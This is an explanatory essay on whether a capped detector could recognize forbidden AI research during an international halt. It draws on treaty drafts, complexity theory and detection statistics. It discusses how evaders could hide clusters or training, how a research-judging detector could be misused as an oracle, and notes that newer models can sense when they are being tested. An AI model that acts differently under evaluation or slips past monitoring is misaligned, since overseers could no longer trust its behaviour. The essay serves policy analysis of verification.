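# Whether Recognizing Dangerous AI Research Requires the Ability to Conduct It

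## What a detector of dangerous AI research would have to recognize

Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) until people know how to build it safely. Such a halt needs a detector to notice and report forbidden AI work. The detector could be inspectors, instruments, software, an AI system, or a mix of them. An AI system is a natural candidate for at least part of the job because it can read far more code than an inspector can, and it can report a violation without passing on a company's trade secrets.

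If recognizing dangerous AI research takes the skill to conduct it, an AI detector could do the research itself, and the halt would depend on the kind of machine it is meant to prevent. If recognition takes less skill, governments could use a capped detector, one kept below the level at which it becomes dangerous, and still catch violations. The skill required may differ between kinds of violation.

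No such halt is in force. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. But on 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and suggested basing the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Detection matters to all such proposals because, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also holding back.

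The question goes back at least to *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He imagined a machine with general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", connected to worldwide surveillance, that would hold back threatening technologies for up to 200 years while humanity worked out what it wanted to build. He listed the objection that the Nanny might fail to recognize a new technology smarter than itself, and replied that the Nanny would be much smarter than the people it watched, like a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. That reply does not work for a capped detector, because it depends on the detector being much smarter than everyone it watches.

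Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, by contrast, argues that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. It proposes a narrow "AI Police" whose strength would come from access to data rather than general intelligence. This system would identify the people and companies doing illegal AI research and detect signs of danger, as smoke is a sign of fire. The paper leaves mostly open what those signs would be.

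Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, state the general dilemma in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI capable enough to help would be so capable that its makers would already need to have aligned it, meaning given it goals that people can safely trust. One of their examples is an AI that develops new technology to stop the spread of dangerous AI, when people could not reliably tell whether its blueprints were safe to use. A detector doesn't invent anything, so the dilemma applies to it only if recognizing takes much the same abilities as inventing. The example doesn't establish that, but it does assume that people find some blueprints hard to check, which is a reason to doubt that detection would be easy.

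### How developers build AI systems

A current AI model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. These numbers are set by training rather than by hand. In training, computers run the model over large amounts of data and adjust the parameters a little at each step to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model, as happens whenever somebody asks a chatbot a question.

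Both kinds of work run on specialized chips, and engineers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it. Hardware is often measured against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and ten thousand would need a little over a day. Developers therefore train leading models in data centers with thousands of chips, while inference on a finished model needs comparatively few.

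Besides compute, developers need training data and algorithms. Algorithms here are the methods for designing the model's internal layout, adjusting its parameters, and dividing the work among many chips. With a better algorithm, a model reaches the same ability with fewer operations, or more ability with the same number. Much of AI researchers' work is finding better algorithms.

### The draft agreement

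*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed current proposal for a halt. It contains a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so the treaty limits training compute instead.

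| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only | One week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than about ten weeks |

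The last column shows why the draft limits unmonitored hardware. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside sites that are open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume that such a cluster runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Its owner could then secretly reach the lower line of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the upper line of 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them into declared sites. A hidden site is a facility that the authorities don't know about.

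Limits on compute would become less effective if research continued as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, an ability that requires 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and a week-long run on a small cluster could produce it. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own. Their draft therefore bans some research and puts other work under supervision, covering better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites that would escape monitoring, and better AI chips or ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

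Restricted research is research that an agreement forbids because it advances frontier AI or undermines monitoring. Even a ban on it would probably work only temporarily. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that such a regime could not, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or some rogue actor would get around the ban.

The numbers in the draft are its drafters' best guesses, which they expect negotiators to change. Existing models would remain in use, including many trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, because developers have already published the parameters of many of them and nobody can recall those. Both the detector's side and the other side would therefore have access to sub-threshold AI, meaning any AI system that the rules still allow.

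A rival scheme from October 2026 would reduce the detector's work. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Members of the group concede in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that someone training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. But they argue that going well beyond GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, all of which an evader would have to disguise. The scheme would do much more to stop large training runs than to stop a researcher with a good idea and a few chips.

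### A place, an activity, an idea

Enforcing rules like these would require recognizing quite different kinds of things. One is a hidden site, which could leave traces in satellite images, electricity records and chip sales records. It is doubtful that anyone could find the small ones, because the difficulty is getting any signal at all. But an analyst who spots an undeclared data center doesn't have to know how to train a model.

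A forbidden training run may take place in a building that inspectors visit every day. Scher and colleagues list ways to watch for one, including measuring the chips' power use, heat and network traffic, and rerunning a declared job to check that the declaration was true. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. These measures take technical knowledge, but the inspectors are looking for a defined activity with a numerical limit, so instruments and fairly simple software could do the task.

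Activity is much harder to judge when it is of a permitted kind but has forbidden content. An existing AI system working through an AI research problem is running inference, which is permitted. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues did not think existing systems were obviously capable enough for this to matter a great deal. But in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took force. A detector would then have to follow what the model is writing and judge its ideas.

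An idea here is a piece of research that would make AI more capable or make monitoring harder. It can be as small as a few lines of code. Scher describes an AI reviewer that screens all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a company and reports only its findings, for example that a program contains a novel training algorithm. One difficulty he names is making sure that such reviewers are "good at the relevant skills", and the main question is how good they would have to be.

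Judging whether a method is novel is different from judging whether it is dangerous. For training runs above 10²² operations, the draft allows only methods on an approved list, so the reviewer has to check whether the code contains anything that is not on the list. The reviewer can do this without working out what a new method would achieve. Deciding whether a new method would advance frontier AI requires a forecast, and Scher regards the downstream effects of research as inherently difficult to predict. He raises this as a problem for any scheme in which researchers submit their plans for approval.

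A detector can sometimes examine the results of research instead of the ideas behind it. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, a model that performs better than its compute would explain is a sign that somebody has made progress. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, because the field has no good way to predict a model's ability from its inputs and newer models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. A detector can also rely on whistleblowers, who already understand the work they report.

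Detecting dangerous AI research seems to require more skill when the detector must recognize activities rather than places, and still more when it must recognize ideas. Evidence about one kind of detection doesn't transfer well to the others. For example, success at finding data centers in satellite images is little evidence of an AI reviewer's ability to judge an unfamiliar training method.

### Who the evaders would be

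An evader is a state, company or group that continues forbidden AI work in secret. Scher considers covert state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. A detector would need to recognize different things in each case.

A covert state project is something like a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its security is highly competent, it may have hidden data centers, and the authorities may not know that it exists. A detector has to find the site first, and Scher considers unknown data centers the most difficult challenge. An evader could use them for experiments and for unmonitored inference. Human experts are a second thing to look for, but only until AI systems can do the research by themselves and the evader needs nothing but compute.

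By contrast, the authorities know where to find an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The company generally obeys the law, and under an agreement it would have to let inspectors in. It is also very good at AI development, and its legal work may be close to the forbidden kind. The detector gets plenty of material and has to judge what it means, so an AI reviewer's skill matters most in this case.

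Rogue academics and poorly funded researchers may act out of ideology. If they make any progress, Scher expects it to come slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a new approach to AI. In the earlier draft, Scher and colleagues worry that an approach other than today's might need far less compute. There would then be no large site to find and no training run above the limit, leaving the idea itself as the main thing to detect.

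### Two meanings of "verification"

Writers on this subject use "verification" in two senses. In computer science, it means checking whether a given answer is correct, as opposed to producing one. In arms control, it means gathering evidence that the parties to an agreement are complying with it, which is also called treaty verification. Scher broadens the arms-control sense to cover anything that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules, including some measures that only prevent violations.

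Treaty verification rarely yields a plain yes or no, so it matters how often a detector errs in each direction. Its detection rate is the share of violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent projects it flags. If one research project in a thousand breaks the rules, a detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about eleven innocent projects for every guilty one. Somebody able to tell the difference would have to review each flagged project, which again raises the question of how much skill that takes.

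Verifying a treaty with satellite photographs of a hidden site involves hardly any checking in the computer scientist's sense. An AI system that verifies a treaty by reviewing a company's code does have to check in that sense, and the hope is that checking the code is easier than producing it. This is true of mathematical proofs, since a simple program can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, however hard the proof was to find. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a problem when they discuss AI systems that only write proofs. "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, so a program cannot check it. The same problem applies to dangerous research, which nobody has defined mathematically.

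## Theory: when checking is easier than producing

The idea that a limited detector could catch more able researchers gets much of its support from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Complexity theorists know many problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. AI safety researchers often shorten this to "verification is easier than generation". If the slogan holds for AI research, a limited detector could judge work it could not do.

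### P and NP

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat these as the problems a computer can solve quickly. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a yes answer when given a short piece of evidence, called a certificate. Every true yes has such a certificate, and no certificate can make the computer accept a false yes.

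Sudoku is the usual example, and RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* uses it. The question is whether a partly filled grid has a valid completion, and the certificate is the filled grid. A checker reads nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, 243 entries in all, to confirm that no digit repeats and that the original clues are still there. Trying every way of filling 51 blank cells would mean going through about 5 × 10⁴⁸ possibilities. Better methods skip nearly all of them, and a computer solves a newspaper Sudoku almost instantly. But the theory is about how solving time increases as the grid grows, and nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large grid.

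Checking that a solution exists can be easy even when there is no known easy way to check that none exists. Sudoku doesn't show this, but finding a route through a graph does. Suppose there are 20 towns with roads between some of them, and the question is whether a traveler can visit every town exactly once. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but someone who has found a route can prove it by listing the 20 towns in order, and a checker only has to look up 19 roads. There is no known general way to use a comparably short list to prove that no route exists. Membership in NP guarantees a short certificate only when a solution exists.

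Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem again. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds. It was still open at the end of November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), and most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. That month Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a related 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes VP ≠ VNP as a long-recognized warm-up for P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that proving this conjecture does not settle P versus NP.

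If P ≠ NP, some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Sudoku on grids of any size and the route problem would be among them, because a fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem in NP. But plenty of checkable problems, such as sorting a list, would still be easy to solve. The result would also concern only the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular puzzle could still be easy. And we would learn nothing from it about problems whose answers are hard to check.

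RMF24 cites the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who notes that a proof that P = NP would not break encryption until somebody also found a fast enough algorithm. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, separates the formal conjecture from the looser notion that computers can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently check. It argues that AI has already delivered most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken. Evaders could therefore get much better at producing research even if nobody proves that P = NP.

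### What a proof checker can and cannot do

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a checker can be much less able than the producer. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model proved that certain hypothetical exceptions in number theory, called Landau–Siegel zeros, do not exist. Mathematicians had failed to prove this for decades. They then shortened the model's proof to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

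Software can also do the checking. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, according to TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem*. It reported that verification took another 17 hours in Lean, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Lean can check a proof without being able to find it, and a capped detector needs to be able to check research in the same way.

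Lean can check a claim only after someone has written it in Lean's language. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic warns in its documentation for its VP ≠ VNP proof that no human mathematician has checked the proof, and that Lean cannot establish whether the formal statements match the paper's claims. This limit matters for the Navier–Stokes proof, which relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, as the official problem allows. Scientific American reports that the proof solves the problem "as written", but that many experts imagine the problem without such a force.

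A checker can also confirm that work is correct and still understand very little of it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, but one of them said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Checking correctness would be enough for a detector that only had to confirm a proof, but a reviewer deciding whether research makes AI more capable needs to know what the research is good for.

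### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, objects that "checking is easier than producing" seems plausible because of a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so in his view P ≠ NP would imply only that checking is easier than producing within that class.

His counterexample is about whether programs halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one instruction to print a word is enough, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and halts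 if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H's answer is that D halts, and halts if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

People can still check particular programs despite Turing's result. A program without loops or recursion halts, and running any halting program for long enough will confirm that it halts. But there is no general way to know how long that will take, so a program still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

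One commenter on Wentworth's argument replied that the example compares writing a single easy program with judging all possible programs. A customer who orders a program that halts does not need to judge them all, because they can send back any program they cannot follow and ask for another. The commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments to be sure it was tall enough, but could just ask for a taller one.

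I think this reply succeeds against the halting example, because a supplier who wants to be paid has an incentive to send something clear. But an adversary can look for a program that the customer will wrongly feel sure about, and the customer will keep it, because they send back only what looks doubtful.

A possible remedy is to have somebody else look for the flaw. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, argues that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code but can much more easily judge whether a suspected bug is real once an AI system points to it. Commenters on Wentworth's argument found some support for this in a contest for writing code that looks harmless but does something malicious. One who had looked at some of the entries thought laypeople could recognize the trick quickly once somebody had pointed it out. The counterargument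 was that people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that are hard to recognize, so the absence of such tricks from the record is weak evidence. Juries also hear each lawyer explain what is wrong with the other's case, and still have a reputation for unreliable verdicts.

In detecting AI research, the remedy shifts the need for skill from the judge to whoever finds the flaw. A judge with modest skill may be able to confirm that a particular function contains a forbidden training method, but a person or system must first find that function among millions of lines of code.

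### Wentworth and Christiano on everyday cases

The slogan also draws on everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often uncover fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. The objection in the comments was that these examples look good only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error or investigators to find every fraud. The reply was that a meaningful chance of catching a problem is enough for most delegated work.

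A halt on AI development might need more than that. A moderate detection rate could be enough to deter evaders who would lose a great deal if discovered. But if ten secret projects go ahead anyway and a detector has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one escapes. This matters more if a single success would be a disaster, as people who propose a halt generally think it would be.

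Wentworth believes that most of the difference between his views and those of Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, comes from a disagreement about how easy checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. One example is portable air conditioners with a single hose, which he and Christiano had debated. Buyers don't notice the flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, and he thinks there is about zero chance that Christiano is basically right on this point.

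Some of the replies dispute Wentworth's account of Christiano. *this is not a good characterization of Paul's views* holds that Christiano does not think checking is generally easy and that, in hiring, for example, he thinks it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job. Other commenters pointed out that they can tell a chair is comfortable or a water bottle is watertight without being able to make either. Wentworth answered that an awkward chair or desk often causes a sore neck only hours later, and that most products have some important properties that are not immediately obvious.

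I think the most useful reply was that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against the slogan only if designing a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaw, and it usually isn't. But a capped detector needs checking to be easy as well as easier than producing. If recognizing dangerous research took 95 percent of the ability needed to conduct it, checking would still be easier, but the safety margin would be tiny.

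Wentworth thinks P ≠ NP is likely. He puts the chance that P = NP at 10 to 15 percent, which he guesses is higher than most of his readers would put it. But he argues that most real problems are not in NP. For example, he cannot write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him. A commenter replied that "choose a refrigerator" isn't a hard computational problem, because it isn't a computational problem at all until somebody defines it. That seems right, and it applies equally to "find the dangerous research", so more computing power would not help a detector that has no definition to test against.

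Wentworth gives a similar example from software. Formal methods can in principle prove that a large piece of code from a contractor does what the customer wants, but stating what the customer wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code.

### When many answers are acceptable

A question is easier to answer when more answers are acceptable. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare producing an answer to throwing a dart. A bigger board is easier to hit, but drawing its exact edge, which means determining exactly which answers are acceptable, may be just as hard as before.

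The argument starts from a question with exactly one correct answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only check answers may have to try an enormous number of them to find the correct one, so producing is harder than checking if P ≠ NP.

Now suppose the question has many correct answers. Let S be the set of all possible responses and A the set of acceptable ones. Somebody with a perfect checker can draw responses at random and test each one until one passes, which takes |S|/|A| tries on average, the size of S divided by the size of A. That is a trillion tries if one response in a trillion is acceptable, and ten if one in ten is. Checking doesn't necessarily get harder as A grows. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit is enough to identify them. Checking gets hard when the line between acceptable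 and unacceptable responses is complicated.

AI research looks more like the complicated case. An evader needs only one method that lowers the compute required for a given ability, and there may be many. A detector has to distinguish all of them from the much larger body of ordinary efficiency research, some of it legal. The formula doesn't determine how common the useful methods are, which is an empirical question.

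The formula also gives a reason to be careful about what a detector can recognize. If a detector could reliably tell which proposals would advance frontier AI, someone with access to it could generate proposals with sub-threshold AI and keep the ones it flagged. If one proposal in a thousand were good, finding one would take about a thousand tries. The detector would supply the judgment that the sub-threshold AI lacked. A detector that only compares code with a list of approved methods would be of little use for this, because the list omits bad ideas as well as good ones. So the ability to judge the value of new research can be dangerous even in a system that does no research, and a cap would have to account for who can query the detector and how often.

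### Claims about AI research that have short proofs

Whether checking is easy depends on the exact claim. For example, "This run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP" has a short proof. Records showing that ten thousand H100s ran one job at full speed for two days would be enough.

Inspectors can also test such records without repeating the whole run. Suppose a developer divides its training log into 1,000 segments and saves the model's state at the start of each. If 5 percent of the segments are false, a random sample of 60 will include at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. Rerunning the sample would use roughly 6 percent of the original compute, though the test works only if inspectors can rerun a segment accurately enough to recognize a mismatch.

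The claim "nothing in this line of work will lead to dangerous AI" covers every way in which anyone might later develop the work, combine it with other methods or run it on more hardware. Like "no route exists", it rules out a whole set of possibilities, but nobody can list them here, whereas the towns and roads are at least on a map. Building the dangerous AI would convincingly demonstrate the opposite claim, that the work *will* lead to it, but would also create the danger.

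| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This building contains an undeclared AI cluster | A count of its chips | A search of the building |
| This run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Records of chips, speed and time | A complete log that survives random reruns |
| This code uses a method that is not on the approved list | The lines that contain it | A review of all the code |
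| This idea would make AI much more capable | Experiments, perhaps forbidden ones | No general method |
| No one in this country is doing restricted research | No general method | One confirmed case |

The code review is harder than its row suggests, because a reviewer must recognize a forbidden method even when it is described in unfamiliar terms. But the reviewer has a finite amount of code to check and a list to compare it with, while someone forecasting what an idea will lead to has neither.

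### Asking for papers and searching for a hidden act

The advice to send back anything one cannot check suits a licensing system well, and the draft treaty's rule on approved methods is already a version of it. Under such a rule, the developer has to show that its run qualifies, and inspectors can refuse a proposal they don't understand without having to prove that it is dangerous.

An example from arithmetic shows how much this helps. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a practical way to show, from the 600-digit product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number hands over the two primes, a laptop can confirm the claim in moments. Rejecting any number submitted without its factors therefore makes a practically impossible check easy, and supplying them takes an honest participant almost no effort.

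A strict rule would do more harm in AI research. Honest researchers often cannot explain why a method works or what else it might do, so the rule would block a good deal of harmless research. A government might accept that loss for the largest training runs but not for university projects. The rule also does not solve the problem of a dishonest applicant whose papers look clear but contain something the reviewer misses. Catching such an applicant still depends on the skill of the reviewer and of any critic that helps. Experimenters have trained AI systems to judge answers that they cannot produce themselves, but the theory doesn't settle how far that ability extends.

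Refusing unclear proposals does not stop an evader who never applies. The detector has to find the evidence itself, and coming up with a correct accusation is harder than confirming one, just as solving a Sudoku is harder than checking a completed one. Whistleblowers are valuable partly because they supply the certificate, such as an address, a log file, or the name of a project.

Searching for a violation is still a different task from doing the research, as when an analyst spots an undeclared data center. The draft's registration rule also makes the judgment easier, because an undeclared cluster above the size limit is a violation whatever its owner is doing with it. Success depends mainly on where the detector can look and how strong the traces are, and no skill can recover a signal completely buried in noise.

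With physical sites, the asymmetry between checking and producing helps inspectors confirm a suspicion but not form one. It helps most with activities at declared sites, where the rule is numerical, the operator has to produce records, and inspectors can test a sample of them. With ideas, it helps when a reviewer can compare submitted code with a list or when somebody has already pointed out the offending passage. It helps little in judging where a new idea will lead, and not at all in noticing an idea that its author keeps private.

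## Theory: how far a better detector can go with a given signal

Statistical theory puts an upper limit on how well any detector can perform with a given signal. The limit is the same for a cheap alarm, a human inspector and an AI system far smarter than either, so it restricts how much a government could gain by making its detector smarter.

### Choosing between two hypotheses

A detector uses evidence about a site to choose between two hypotheses, that the site is innocent or that it is doing forbidden work. The evidence is noisy because innocent sites produce different readings, and some readings could come from either kind of site.

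Suppose a meter shows only "low", "medium" or "high", and inspectors know how often each kind of site produces each reading.

| Reading | Innocent sites | Forbidden sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Medium | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| High | 5% | 40% | 8 |

A reading's likelihood ratio is its forbidden share divided by its innocent share. A high reading is eight times as common at forbidden sites as at innocent ones, so its ratio is eight. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma: the best detector flags the readings with the highest ratios first and works down the list until it reaches the false-alarm rate its owner will accept. No other rule with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

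If inspectors can accept false alarms at 5 percent of innocent sites, they should flag only high readings, which will catch 40 percent of violators. Flagging only medium readings would also catch 40 percent, but with five times as many false alarms. If inspectors can accept false alarms at 30 percent of innocent sites, they should flag both, which will catch 80 percent of violators.

To apply the lemma, inspectors need to know both columns. They can fill in the first by measuring ordinary sites, but they may never have seen a forbidden site to measure for the second.

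### A limit for every detector

The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest gap between the probabilities of any group of outcomes. In the example, a medium or high reading has a probability of 80 percent at forbidden sites and 30 percent at innocent ones. No other group of readings has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.5. A distance of 0 means that every reading is equally likely at both kinds of site, and a distance of 1 means that the two kinds have no readings in common.

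Every detector, whatever goes on inside it, ends up flagging some group of readings. Its detection rate is the probability of that group at forbidden sites, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of the same group at innocent sites. The gap between the two rates can't be larger than the largest gap there is, so:

**detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance**

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply this bound to telling AI-written text from human writing and note that a likelihood-ratio detector can reach it. In the meter example, flagging medium and high readings reaches the bound, since 80 = 30 + 50.

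More analysis of the same evidence can't raise the limit. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, study how well an attacker could tell whether a database includes a particular person, which is also a choice between two hypotheses. They prove that no processing of the evidence makes the hypotheses easier to tell apart. A neural network's score and an expert's written assessment are both processed versions of the reading. A smarter analyst loses less of the information in the reading but can't add to it without other evidence.

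### Bell curves at a 1 percent false-alarm rate

Many measurements cluster around an average in a bell curve. Suppose innocent sites of a certain size use an average of 100 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and forbidden sites use an average of 110 with the same spread, so the two curves are one standard deviation apart. To limit false alarms to 1 percent of innocent sites, the alarm threshold must be 123.3 megawatt-hours, and only 9 percent of forbidden sites use more than that.

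In general, the best detection rate at a 1 percent false alarm rate is Φ(d − 2.33), where d is the separation in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This follows from a formula in Dong and colleagues.

| Separation | Total variation distance | Limit from the bound | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
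| 3 | 0.87 | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 96% | 95% |

At one standard deviation, the most intelligent detector possible would miss 91 percent of violators. Doubling the separation would quadruple the number it caught.

The table also shows that the total variation bound is loose when false alarms must be rare. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) finds the same for tests of whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and proves a bound for that case that falls toward zero along with the false-alarm rate. A detector screening a whole country needs a very low false-alarm rate, so its limit may be far below the total variation bound.

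### Pooling many observations

Repeated observation can make a weak signal strong. If a single reading separates forbidden sites from innocent ones by only 0.2 standard deviations, the best detector catches 1.7 percent of forbidden sites at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, hardly better than picking sites at random. Averaging 400 independent readings keeps the same average gap between forbidden and innocent sites but cuts the noise by a factor of √400, or 20. This raises the separation to 0.2 × 20 = 4 standard deviations and the best detection rate to 95 percent. With half the separation per reading, the detector would need four times as many readings to do as well.

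The detector doesn't have to collect 400 readings at every site. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test that updates the odds after each reading and stops once they clearly favor one side. By his approximations, this test would reach about the same error rates here with an average of 150 readings at an innocent site and 210 at a forbidden one.

But the forbidden work may end first, because a small unmonitored cluster could reach the draft treaty's lower compute limit in about a week. Seven daily readings would bring the separation only to 0.53 and the detection rate to 4 percent. Hourly readings would raise the detection rate to 60 percent if they were independent. But readings taken close together are often correlated, because a heat wave, for example, affects all of them. With a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair, 400 readings would give a separation of 1.8 instead of 4, and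 no number of readings would raise it above 2.

Two papers from 2023 appear to disagree about detecting AI-written text because one considers a single text and the other many. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* shows that as AI writing comes to resemble human writing, even the best possible detector becomes unreliable. When the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing is below 0.2, the detector has less than a 70 percent chance of ranking a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Chakraborty and colleagues answer that a social media account has many posts, and that a detector with enough of them can tell the two kinds of writing apart unless they are identical. If the posts are not independent of one another, detection is still possible but takes more of them.

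A forbidden training run is like the account with many posts, since the chips repeat nearly the same operations for days or months. A research idea is more like the single text, since its author may write it down only once, leaving the detector nothing to average.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 100,000 buildings in a country could hold a forbidden cluster, and 10 of them do. A test with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag 9 of those 10, along with about 1,000 buildings without one. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged buildings would hold a cluster. A team that inspected one flagged building a day would need nearly three years to visit them all.

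Applying a second, independent test of equal quality to only the flagged buildings leaves about 8 hidden sites and 10 false alarms, which the team could visit in under three weeks. The tests are independent only if their errors have different causes. If a cold-storage warehouse sets off a heat sensor because it uses a lot of electricity, an electricity meter will probably flag it too.

Making the original test stricter is much less effective. Getting down to 10 false alarms would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. If the readings follow bell curves, the detection rate would then drop from 90 percent to 46 percent, and the team would find only four or five of the ten sites.

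A tip can help as much as a second test. If a whistleblower says that one of 100 particular buildings contains a hidden site, the original test produces about one false alarm and has a 90 percent chance of flagging the right building.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment modeled on airport baggage screening, people missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when fewer than one in a hundred did. Human reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of violations in practice than on a test set where violations are common.

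### Innocent cases that look guilty

So far, all innocent sites have shared one set of probabilities. In practice, some innocent sites look far more like violators than others, and the detector may not know which ones. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for universities trying to catch students who submit AI-written essays. Each student writes differently, and the university usually doesn't know how a particular student writes.

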